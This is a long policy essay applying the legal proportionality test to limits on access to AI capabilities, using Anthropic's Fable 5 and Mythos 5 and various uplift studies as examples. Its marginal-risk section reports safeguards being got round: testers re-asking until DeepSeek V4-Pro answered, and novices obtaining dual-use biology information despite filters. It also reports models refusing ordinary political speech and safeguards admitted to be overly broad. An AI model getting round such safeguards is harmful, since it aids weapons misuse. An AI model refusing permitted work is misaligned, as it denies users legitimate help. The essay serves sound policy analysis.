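# Proportionality and least-restrictive-means tests for limits on access to AI capabilities

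## Limits on access to AI capabilities and the four-step proportionality test

An access limit keeps some or all people from using an AI capability, wholly or in part, because of the harm it might enable. Companies that build advanced AI models sometimes impose such limits, as do the governments that oversee them. For instance, a model that can help design medicines can also help someone design a weapon, so its developer has to decide who may use it. Courts in many countries already judge restrictions on people's freedom with the proportionality test, which asks four questions about a restriction's aim, its effect, the alternatives to it and the burden it imposes. Judges developed the test for police orders and statutes, but most of it also applies to access limits.

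A real example of the medicine case came in June 2026, when Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. The company reported that Mythos 5 sped up parts of its protein designers' work about tenfold, and that nine of the 14 protein targets in one study yielded strong drug candidates. It also tested its models on adeno-associated viruses, which are used to deliver gene therapies, by having them predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The models beat specialised protein models without specific training for the task. Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

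Such capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. It is often impossible to tell from a request alone which end it serves, because a gene therapist and a weapon-maker may need the same answer. At launch, Anthropic decided to send most of the public's biology and chemistry requests to an older, weaker model and to plan fuller access for a small number of life-science researchers. It could have chosen much looser or much stricter limits.

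### The forms an access limit takes

The table lists the forms roughly from mildest to most severe. A legitimate user is someone who would use the capability for lawful and harmless purposes. A classifier is a smaller AI system that scans requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous.

| Form | What happens | What a legitimate user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer keeps records of use and searches them for misuse | Some privacy, but no capability |
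| Blocking some requests | A classifier stops requests it judges dangerous | Answers on the blocked subjects |
| Fallback | A less capable model answers the blocked request | The difference in quality between the two models |
| Vetted access | Only people or organisations whose identity, purpose and security the developer has checked may use the capability | The whole capability, until they apply and pass |
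| Exclusion of a group | Nobody in some category, such as the residents of one country, may use it | The whole capability, with no way to qualify |
| Release to nobody | The developer keeps the capability from all outside users | The whole capability, for everyone |

Developers combine these measures. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic kept all traffic for 30 days, ran classifiers, used fallback, and reserved the less restricted versions for vetted users.

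The ranking is only rough, because the breadth of a limit matters as well as its type. On a single request, fallback is less restrictive than refusal. But Anthropic had previously refused only a narrow selection of queries related to biological weapons, and with Fable 5 it moved to fallback on most of biology and chemistry. The change affected far more people, though each of them lost less. A law firm with confidential files might also mind having its traffic stored for 30 days more than it minds an occasional refusal.

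The milder forms also depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes release as a gradient from fully open to fully closed, and notes that a developer who serves a model remotely can monitor it, cap its use and block individual users. Most or all of these controls don't work on people who run a downloaded copy on their own machines, so much of what the table lists is unavailable for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are public.

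### The four steps

Mathews (2017), in *Proportionality Review in Administrative Law*, explains the test using the example of a transport minister who bans most heavy trucks from highways during the day at weekends. The variations on it below are hypothetical.

A court first asks whether the measure has a legitimate aim, meaning a purpose that the authority may pursue. Nearly every measure passes this step. The ban passes because a transport ministry may act to reduce congestion and improve safety. It would fail if it were meant to ruin one haulier who had criticised the minister.

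A restriction passes the suitability step if it would advance its aim at all. It need not be the best measure available, or even a very good one. The ban is suitable if it takes some trucks off crowded roads. If hardly any trucks drive at weekends anyway, the ban burdens the few that do and achieves nothing.

A measure fails the necessity test, also called the least-restrictive-means test, if a less restrictive measure would achieve the aim as well. Suppose the jams form on only four holiday routes. A ban on those four would clear the jams equally well and let trucks keep running on all other routes, so the nationwide ban fails. Courts differ on how closely the alternative must match the original measure and on how far to trust the government's claim that no alternative exists.

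In the last step, called balancing or proportionality in the narrow sense, the court decides whether the good a limit achieves justifies the loss it imposes. If no smaller ban would work, the court must weigh faster journeys and fewer crashes against lost trade and spoiled food. Mathews says judges cannot avoid policy assessments and value judgments at this step.

### From Prussian police law to human rights law

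*Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) traces proportionality to German jurists of the late eighteenth century who wanted to limit the police power, a term that then covered nearly everything the state did for order and welfare. One of them, Carl Gottlieb Svarez, told the Prussian crown prince in lectures that a restriction must avert a hardship greater "by a wide margin" than the one it causes.

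The idea gained force when Prussia's Higher Administrative Court opened in 1875. In one 1886 case, police had ordered a landowner to remove a post at the edge of his property for public safety. The court held that they could require him only to light it after dark. In another case that year, police had closed a shop because its owner sold brandy without a licence. The court reasoned that only the brandy sales were unlawful, so closing the shop went further than necessary. A developer faces much the same choice when it can either block weapon-related requests or withdraw a whole model.

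Early courts mostly stopped at the necessity step. In 1929 a court in Jena considered the case of a hunter who had shot and wounded a fleeing trespasser. The judges expressly refused to weigh the interests at stake and ruled the shooting permissible because they found that the hunter had no milder way to stop the man. In 1953 the jurist Rupprecht Krauss pointed out that if necessity is the only standard, a negligible public interest can justify a severe intrusion.

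According to Stone Sweet and Mathews, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court first separated necessity from balancing in its Pharmacy judgment of 11 June 1958 (BVerfG, 1958). A Bavarian law allowed a new pharmacy only if the public needed it and it would not do too much economic damage to neighbouring pharmacies. The court sorted restrictions on work into three levels. The least severe are rules about how people practise a trade. The next level covers personal qualifications, such as training. The most severe are conditions that applicants cannot influence, such as whether existing pharmacies are prospering. Lawmakers may move to a more severe level only if they can show it is highly probable that measures at the level below cannot deal with the danger. The Bavarian rule belonged to the most severe level, and the court struck it down.

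These levels fit access limits rather well. Monitoring and blocking regulate how people use a model. Vetting sets a qualification that a serious applicant can meet, while a nationality bar sets a condition that no one can meet through training or good conduct. The court also suspected that rules at the strictest level often serve to shield established businesses from competition. That suspicion applies to AI to some extent. One of Fable 5's classifiers screens for attempts to copy the model's abilities into competing models. Anthropic justifies it on the grounds that such copies could spread without safeguards, but it plainly also protects the company's commercial position. Someone applying the first step would want to consider those two aims separately.

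Canada followed in 1986 with the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Her Majesty the Queen v. David Edwin Oakes* (*R v Oakes*). Canadian narcotics law presumed that anyone in possession of drugs was trafficking in them unless the accused produced evidence to the contrary. Chief Justice Dickson accepted that fighting the drug trade was important enough to limit a right. But the law failed the rational connection test, which corresponds to suitability, because possession of a very small quantity of drugs is no ground for inferring an intent to traffic.

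The UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) recounts how Lord Reed drew on *Oakes* for the four questions he set out for British courts in a 2013 case about an Iranian bank. By then, versions of the test had also spread to South Africa, Israel, the European Union and the European Court of Human Rights. In United Nations human rights law, *General Comment No. 27*, on freedom of movement, requires a restriction to be the "least intrusive instrument" among those that might work. UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, cites a 1979 European judgment to teach that "necessary" means more than useful, reasonable or desirable.

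### Why the steps come in order

Each step depends on the one before. Until the aim is clear, nobody can judge whether a measure advances it or whether an alternative would do as well. The legal scholar Peter Lerche observed in 1961 that a government could easily exploit this, since almost any measure looks necessary if its purpose is broad enough. Canadian courts therefore want a specific aim that does not simply restate the chosen means, according to *Section 1*, the Department of Justice Canada's guide to the Canadian Charter clause that permits limits on rights. "Keeping people without training in virology from making a pandemic virus" is a better aim for an access limit than "preventing misuse", which is too broad a standard for comparing measures.

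The middle steps can be defined more precisely. Let *e(m)* stand for how far a measure *m* advances the aim, and *b(m)* for the burden it imposes. The measure is suitable if *e(m)* is above zero, or above some agreed minimum. It is necessary if there is no available alternative *n* with *e(n)* ≥ *e(m)* and *b(n)* < *b(m)*. Economists would say that the measures that pass both tests form a Pareto frontier, where reducing the burden means giving up some protection.

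In an invented example, excluding every user in a region would stop 80 of 100 dangerous attempts and shut out 10,000 legitimate users. Vetting would also stop 80 but shut out only 2,000, while a classifier would stop 60 and deny answers to 100 legitimate users. Exclusion fails the necessity test because vetting protects equally well and shuts out a fifth as many legitimate users. This result holds however much weight is given to an attempt or a user. Vetting and the classifier both pass, because vetting stops more attempts and the classifier affects fewer legitimate users. Choosing between them requires balancing, which means deciding whether stopping 20 more attempts is worth shutting out 1,900 more people.

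Failure therefore has a different consequence at each step. If the aim is illegitimate, redesigning the measure cannot justify it. If the measure is unsuitable, the authority should drop it, because it restricts access without advancing the aim. If the measure is unnecessary, the authority may keep its aim but must switch to the less restrictive means. Failure at balancing is the hardest to accept, because even the least restrictive measure that works this well does too much harm, and the authority has to settle for less protection.

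De Hert (2024) argues in *Proportionality in modern regulatory states confused about priorities* that European judges often reason without a strict structure, and that scholars dismiss the many unstructured judgments as badly reasoned instead of counting them as evidence. The last step also decides fewer cases than its prominence suggests. The Department of Justice Canada lists only one case in which the Supreme Court found that a measure passed every earlier step but failed the final balancing. Anyone who applies all four steps in order to a limit on AI access is therefore following the test more closely than many judges do.

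### What suits access limits, and what does not

The textbook version is still useful here because it requires whoever imposes a limit to give reasons and look for narrower measures, of which AI developers have plenty. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than ideal, and said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner. The safeguards could still have passed the necessity step. If the company had no narrower filter that it trusted, the alternative in June 2026 was to delay the release, which would have left everyone with less access. But a limit that passes at launch may fail a few months later, once a better classifier exists.

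Regulators have already begun to apply the test to a related question about AI. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply suitability, necessity and balancing to the safety testing that EU law requires of developers. They compared three ways of measuring whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The costlier methods were more informative, so each was necessary for some level of effectiveness, and the choice between them depended on balancing. However, they considered the burden on developers, not on people to whom a developer refuses access.

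Access limits raise three difficulties that the old cases did not. The first is that Anthropic is a private company, whereas the Prussian police and the Bavarian legislature were state bodies, and companies do not ordinarily have to justify turning away a customer.

The harms are also far more uncertain. The Pharmacy judgment generally allowed the strictest kind of restriction only against a serious danger that was provable or highly probable. It is hard to see how anyone could show this for an AI-assisted pandemic, which might be very unlikely in any given year but could still kill millions. Read literally, the standard would rule out the strictest restrictions even where the possible harm seems to call for them.

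Finally, the losses fall on many people whom nobody can identify. David Oakes knew which law affected him and could challenge it in court. A patient whose treatment arrives two years late because a chemist got an answer from a weaker model will never learn of the connection and has no case to bring.

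## Whether the test applies when a company, and not a state, refuses access

In June 2026, Anthropic and then the US government restricted the same AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic applied its own safeguards, and on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

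Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the federal government, claiming a "contractual right and license" to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). A chemist who got weaker answers under Anthropic's own safeguards would have struggled to find anyone to sue, because nobody had promised her better answers and constitutional rights mostly bind governments, not companies.

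Anyone applying the proportionality test to her case must show that the limit takes something from her that deserves protection, and that Anthropic owes her a justification for taking it.

### What an access limit restricts

Freedom of information is the most obvious right to invoke. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most of the world's states, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), an official interpretation of the article, extends this protection to every electronic means of expression. A government may restrict the freedom only through a sufficiently precise law, only for listed purposes such as national security or public health, and only if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. It must also show a "direct and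 immediate connection" between the expression and the threat. Restrictions on websites and similar systems should generally target specific content, and the Committee rejects generic bans on whole systems. On that reading, a rule against answers about enhancing viruses would be easier to justify than a ban on an entire model.

Most chatbot answers fit Article 19 comfortably. Someone who asks how a virus enters a cell is seeking information, whether the answer comes from a library or a model. The fit gets worse as models do more of the work themselves. If a model searches a company's code overnight, finds a flaw and writes a program to exploit it, the user has received a little information and a great deal of labour, which is hard to describe as expression.

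Company refusals can restrict speech at the core of freedom of expression. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of those about countries with restrictive ones. The Board could not determine the cause, but it treats the refusals as a threat to free expression, including the right to seek and receive information. Political criticism is the kind of speech that human rights law values most, while help with redesigning a virus is far from the core of what that freedom protects.

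The chemist might have a stronger claim under the right to benefit from scientific progress, which appears in a companion treaty, the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* raises this right in a footnote on export controls, which can cut off computing power and scientific capacity in countries with no link to the security concern. The brief accepts that controls on AI infrastructure tend to affect expression only indirectly, but argues that their breadth still calls for a careful search for less restrictive means.

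All of these arguments have a gap when a company refuses access. A right to receive information protects a listener from anyone who interferes with her access to a willing speaker. That describes the Commerce order, since Anthropic was willing to serve its foreign customers, but not Anthropic's own safeguards, where the speaker is unwilling. The UN Human Rights Committee recognises a right to demand information from an unwilling holder, but only from public bodies and others that carry out public functions.

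The German Pharmacy judgment concerned freedom of occupation. The applicant could not open his pharmacy at all, whereas a software tester without the best model can still test software, only more slowly. The interest in access becomes stronger if the trade comes to require the tool, for instance because clients will no longer pay for work done without it. It was strongest in June 2026 for Anthropic's foreign employees, because the order also covered them and cut them off from the models they were working on.

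The remaining interest is the ordinary one in using a helpful tool. It is weaker than a right, because people have no general claim to the best products that exist. But it still has some value, and the total loss across millions of users could be very large.

The stronger a person's interest in access, the more evidence a limit should need. Suppose a developer's experts estimate a one-in-five chance that blocking a subject would prevent any misuse. That may be enough to justify withholding a convenience. If the block would keep researchers from doing a large part of their work, the developer should test the estimate before relying on it. A government that blocked political information on the same estimate would fail the test, because a one-in-five chance falls far short of a direct and immediate connection.

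A stronger interest also weighs more in balancing. In the earlier invented example, vetting stopped 20 more of the dangerous attempts than a classifier did but shut out 1,900 more legitimate users, or 95 for each extra attempt stopped. If each user loses a convenience worth one unit, vetting is worthwhile if stopping an attempt is worth more than 95 units. If each loses part of a livelihood, worth ten units, that threshold rises to 950.

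### When a state imposes the limit

Several leading developers are American, so the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech against the government, matters a good deal. US courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that forbid a communication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how this doctrine would apply if the government classified AI research as secret, or required developers to get its approval before releasing a model or selling access to it through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model on the developer's own computers).

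Mark and Scher expect courts to treat classification as a classic prior restraint, because it would forbid researchers to publish. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. In 1971 the US government tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department study, and lost. Mark and Scher take their standard from that case: the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". They know of one court that has squarely addressed research so sensitive that it is secret from the moment it is created. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter that included the sources, so no higher court ruled on it.

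In their view, limits on release or API access would probably face more lenient review as administrative prior restraints. An approval scheme allows publication once the developer meets its conditions. Courts accept such schemes if they have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and if the government has to justify each refusal.

What is restricted also differs. Scientists write papers and training algorithms partly to communicate with one another, and the First Amendment protects academic freedom. A model's weights are numbers that instruct a machine, and engineers don't discuss them individually. Mark and Scher therefore think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms but not the weights.

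A government defending an approval scheme could also rely on weaker evidence of danger. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a group wanted to teach law and peaceful conflict resolution to two organisations that the United States had listed as terrorist. The Supreme Court upheld the ban on such help without requiring proof that either organisation was about to attack the country. Mark and Scher infer that future harms can justify a limit on releasing a model. They think the spread of biological weapons with AI help would fit this precedent better than a loss of human control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

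The distinction is convincing for weights but less so for API access, because an API customer receives only text. Mark and Scher favour restricting dangerous models, but they think the First Amendment likely protects text that people use a model to produce, and they concede that even instructions for a bioweapon would count as speech. A rule about which subjects a model may discuss could therefore face the demanding review that US courts reserve for restrictions on content. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or a model's output is speech, so all of this is a prediction about how courts would rule.

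The Commerce order had few of the features that make an approval scheme acceptable. Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible legal basis for it but called the letter "standardless" and urged Congress to create a proper framework. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Legion argued in its complaint, among other things, that Fable and its outputs are informational materials, which a US sanctions statute shields from control. The user's interest in information therefore had at least some legal basis in a case against the state.

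### When a company imposes the limit

The First Amendment gives the chemist no claim against Anthropic, and Article 19 helps her only indirectly. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, states must protect people from private acts that impair freedom of expression, so far as the right is "amenable to application between private persons". The Committee also wants states to prevent private media groups from becoming so dominant that they harm the diversity of sources. A legislature could cite both passages to justify regulating a developer whose model most people rely on for information. Until a legislature acts, the developer has no duty that a user could enforce.

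The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) set a standard of conduct for every business that goes beyond what national law requires, though they create no new obligations in international law. Companies should avoid infringing human rights, including those in both covenants, so the rights to work and to benefit from science count along with free expression. The standard covers omissions as well as actions, so it can apply to a company's refusal to provide something. A company should investigate its effects on people before it starts a new activity, consult those it may affect, and keep checking afterwards. It should judge the severity of an effect by its scale, its scope and whether it can be undone.

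These principles apply to the people an attacker might kill as much as to the users a developer turns away. A pandemic is about as severe as a harm can be on all three measures. Refusing access can do little harm, as when a chemist loses an afternoon to a poor answer, or irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug. A developer can therefore infringe rights by serving too many people or too few. Under the principles, it should take severity seriously, but they contain no least-restrictive-means test for choosing between these risks.

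Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that a private actor with power over other people's lawful conduct may restrict it only when necessary, and only in the least restrictive way that deals with the problem. They are writing about websites that block AI agents, programs that search, shop or negotiate online on a user's behalf. The restriction has to address a concrete risk, which can be established by past incidents, by audits, or by safety tests that reveal a credible way for harm to occur. Fraud, overloaded servers and threats to other people's privacy may justify a block, but protecting a market position or guarding against a purely speculative danger probably does not.

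Pattison and colleagues want legislators to make this the law, and do not claim that it already is. They acknowledge that US competition law is unpromising, since the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that firms generally have no duty to aid competitors. One of their main examples is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose agents shop on Amazon for users. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, reports that an appeals court has vacated the injunction against those agents in a ruling that limits the reach of computer crime laws. The ruling weakens websites' legal means of blocking agents, but it does not impose a general duty to admit them.

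Part of the argument does not apply to developers. Amazon's customers are already entitled to browse its shop, and the agent is only a different way of doing so. Pattison and colleagues compare it to a choice of browser. A member of the public who wants Mythos 5 is not already entitled to use it. She is asking for the model itself, which belongs to the company refusing her.

Their point about power applies better to companies, but how far depends on the market. Suppose a dozen developers sell equally capable coding models and one of them turns away gambling companies. The gambling companies can buy from another developer, so the refusal hardly affects what they can do. But suppose only one developer has a model that can find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software, and it gives 50 organisations access. A hospital left off the list stays exposed until it gets access or somebody else repairs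 the flaw. The developer's decision then has consequences much like a public authority's, so it seems to owe the hospital reasons for leaving it out.

Reliance also strengthens the claim. Legion had built a business on Fable 5 before it lost the model, so it was worse off than a firm that had never had access. If Anthropic had withdrawn the model by its own choice, Legion could have made a similar moral complaint, though its legal position would have depended on the contract.

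The requirement of concrete risk is also appropriate for developers, as long as test results count as evidence. Anthropic's virus experiments, for example, revealed an ability that someone might misuse before anyone was known to have done so. A developer that blocked a whole subject without such tests, only because it sounded alarming, would fail the standard.

### The freedom to refuse a sale

A defender of the companies can reply that sellers are free to choose their customers, subject to laws against discrimination and monopoly. A publisher may turn down a manuscript, and a consultant a client, without proving that no milder response was available. Anthropic built its models at enormous expense, and its refusal to sell one leaves nobody worse off than if it had never built it. *Trinko* confirms that sellers are often free to refuse even a rival who badly needs what they have, and ordinary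 users have weaker claims under competition law than rivals do.

A duty to justify limits might also backfire. If a developer had to defend every restriction on a model it released but could withhold a model without explanation, its safest course would be to release nothing, and the chemist would lose the weaker access she has now. Extending the duty to unreleased models would remove that incentive, but it would mean that a company wrongs the public by finishing a product and not selling it. Few people would accept that about a drug company or a software firm, let alone about a developer that considers its model dangerous.

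Companies also face possible liability. The United Nations principles warn that most countries prohibit complicity in crime, which under international criminal law generally means knowingly giving practical help that has a substantial effect on the crime. Civil courts may also hear claims that a company contributed to a harm. Careful checks beforehand strengthen the company's defence but do not guarantee its success. Selling a general-purpose model is very different from knowingly helping a particular attacker. But if a developer's own tests had revealed a dangerous ability, and it loosened its safeguards because an outsider thought a narrower filter would do, its decision would be harder to defend after an attack. It seems unfair to hold a company liable for the failure of safeguards that someone else set.

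This argument is strong against giving every disappointed user a right to sue, but much weaker as a reason for companies to give no justification at all. A company can be legally free to refuse access and still decide badly, just as an employer who is free to choose among applicants can reject the wrong one. The comparison with a product nobody built also fails once a company chooses between users, because a hospital that is refused access may face competitors or attackers who have the tool.

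Liability is also a reason to want some test other than the company's own sense of caution. Victims may sue a developer that blocks too little, but a patient whose treatment comes late because it blocked too much will never know why. A company that follows its own legal interest will therefore tend to restrict more than it should.

On balance, a developer with many competitors owes its users little beyond honesty about what it sells. If a developer is the only source of an important capability, or withdraws something people have come to depend on, it owes them reasons for the limit and a serious search for a narrower one. This is a moral conclusion, and existing law supports it only in some cases.

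### What follows if the test binds, and if it does not

Suppose the chemist can show that vetting people like her would prevent as much misuse as sending everyone's chemistry requests to a weaker model. If the test is legally binding, she can ask a court to strike down the limit. In many countries she could already try this against a state order. Against a company, she would normally need new legislation of the kind Pattison and colleagues propose. Judges would then decide how much danger the public has to accept, in a field where the evidence is uncertain and partly secret.

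If the test binds only morally, a customer refused access under a limit that fails it has no remedy in court, but Anthropic has still wronged her. It should change the limit, even if vetting costs it money, or explain why it can't. It can't answer her by pointing to its right to choose its customers. Employees, journalists and other customers can raise the objection on her behalf.

The test may also be only a guide to making good decisions. In that case Anthropic has wronged nobody, but it has made a mistake by its own standards, because it has given up the chemist's business and her research without making anyone safer. The necessity step is therefore almost as strong when the law does not apply, but the balancing step is much weaker. A judge would have to weigh the losses to the chemist and her patients along with the danger to the public. A company that uses the test only for its own guidance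 can set the weights itself, and it may give more weight to a possible lawsuit than to a patient it will never hear from.

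## The harm a limit would prevent

A limit on access to a model won't necessarily stop every attack that someone might carry out with that model. If a person who can't get Mythos 5 carries out the same attack with another model, the limit hasn't prevented it, so the attack shouldn't count in judging whether the limit is suitable.

The harm a limit prevents is the difference between the harm that would occur without it and the harm that would still occur with it. Strictly, the suitability test requires only that this difference be above zero. Balancing also depends on the size of the difference, which depends on how probable and how severe the harm would be.

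### Marginal risk

This difference is usually called marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available tools already make possible. The idea comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which is about models with public weights. Critics feared that these models would help people make bioweapons, among other things, and researchers had found that they could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the same information was on the internet, so the finding did not by itself show that the models added danger.

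They proposed six steps for judging a threat: name the threat and the likely attackers, establish how much of the harm already occurs, list the existing defences, examine the evidence that the model adds to the harm, assess how easily defenders could adapt, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. In their own analysis, open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but a lot from fake sexual images, because the models let people with no special skill produce pictures of a particular person.

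Advances in AI have since made the finding about software flaws outdated, but the method still works. Its creators acknowledged that it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

An estimate of the harm a limit would prevent depends heavily on the baseline. The right baseline is everything an attacker could still use with the limit in force, including any fallback model. A model might help an attacker much more than a search engine would, but hardly more than a competitor's model.

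### Rival models, open weights and bypasses

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor to Mythos 5 that was unusually good at hacking, and gave it to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Within a month, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI had nearly caught up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. These figures suggest that withholding Mythos Preview could prevent very little harm.

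The gap later turned out to be wider. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, explains that some early comparisons used a weaker test version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index, which put the released version about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about three. By that measure, the limit withheld roughly four months of progress from people who could already use GPT-5.5.

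Epoch AI also separates two abilities that an attacker needs, finding flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of known flaws. Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at writing exploits, but its advantage in finding flaws was much less certain. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, had already used several AI tools on their code, and Mythos Preview found only one more vulnerability, a minor one. A limit on writing exploits could therefore prevent more harm than a limit on finding flaws.

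If every developer rejects a limit because attackers could switch to a rival's model, they can fail to prevent harm that they could have prevented together. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models. If one imposes a limit, attackers can use the other two models, and if a second follows, they can still use the third. The limits prevent harm only once all three developers adopt them. The first two limits look useless when judged individually, but the third would achieve nothing without them. A developer should therefore consider whether its rivals are likely to follow. A regulator that can bind all three at once has a stronger case for a limit than any one developer does.

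Models with public weights are a harder problem because nobody can withdraw them. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. On cyber tasks, the open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again. A full attempt at a simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed Claude Opus 4.6.

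For many cyber capabilities, then, a limit delays harm more than it prevents it. In a hypothetical case, a limit stops four attacks a month until an open model catches up after five months. It prevents 20 attacks, rather than the 48 it would prevent if it worked for a full year. The benefit is larger if defenders use the delay to repair vulnerable systems. If they repair half of them in those five months, half of the later attacks fail too. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the delay could be longer for the most dangerous abilities.

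People can also get past a limit. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices commercial AI models for difficult biology problems, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. The models dated from 2025, and Anthropic has since widened its filters considerably, but the figure is still a reason not to assume that an existing safeguard works.

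These effects multiply together. Suppose 100 people a year attempt some serious harm, and a new model would raise each one's chance of success from 1% to 3%. Without a limit, the model would add two successful attacks a year. If 60% of the attackers would switch to an equally good substitute and a quarter of the rest would get past the limit, the limit would prevent only 30% of the added harm, or 0.6 attacks a year. That is enough to meet the suitability requirement, but far less than the two attacks a year the model would add.

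### Trials of biological uplift

The harm a limit would prevent depends on the model's uplift, which is the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from using it. The most direct way to measure uplift is to compare a group given the model with a group given only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with an adeno-associated virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best available models, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

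Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. With AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. A later statistical model of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

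The trial does not show that AI is useless to a novice. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Commentators also disagreed about why people failed. Some blamed a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain only through practice, and others blamed the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for a task that involved choosing pieces of DNA and joining them. They found that only 29 people in the AI group had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The original count had suggested that most people lacked the manual skill, because 56 had asked for the right pieces and only 12 had finished,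 but many of the 56 had asked for wrong pieces as well.

The novices were better at laboratory work than the trial suggested, and the advice they received was worse. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, their colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, doubt that inexperience offers much protection. They argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. A developer would be unwise to rely on the 2025 result when deciding who may use a model from late 2026.

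The effect was far larger for work done on computers. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted, though the comparison somewhat favours the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, which suggests that more practised users could get better results from them.

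As tests of how much a model could help an attacker, planning exercises fall between quizzes and laboratory trials. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 people with little or no relevant education to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had an unreleased Amazon model and others had only the internet. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revisions of earlier plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard, and biology showed the least uplift. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, after which the model no longer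 exceeded the thresholds.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a more worrying result. People had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a bioweapon. Those with a version of Claude Opus 4 that had no safeguards scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors than those with only the internet. The two companies tested different models and scored the plans differently, so both results may be right. But making a weapon takes much more than a written plan. Gupta and colleagues could not ask anyone to carry out a plan, and Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. A real attacker can, however, keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

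### Experts and the review of Mythos 5.1

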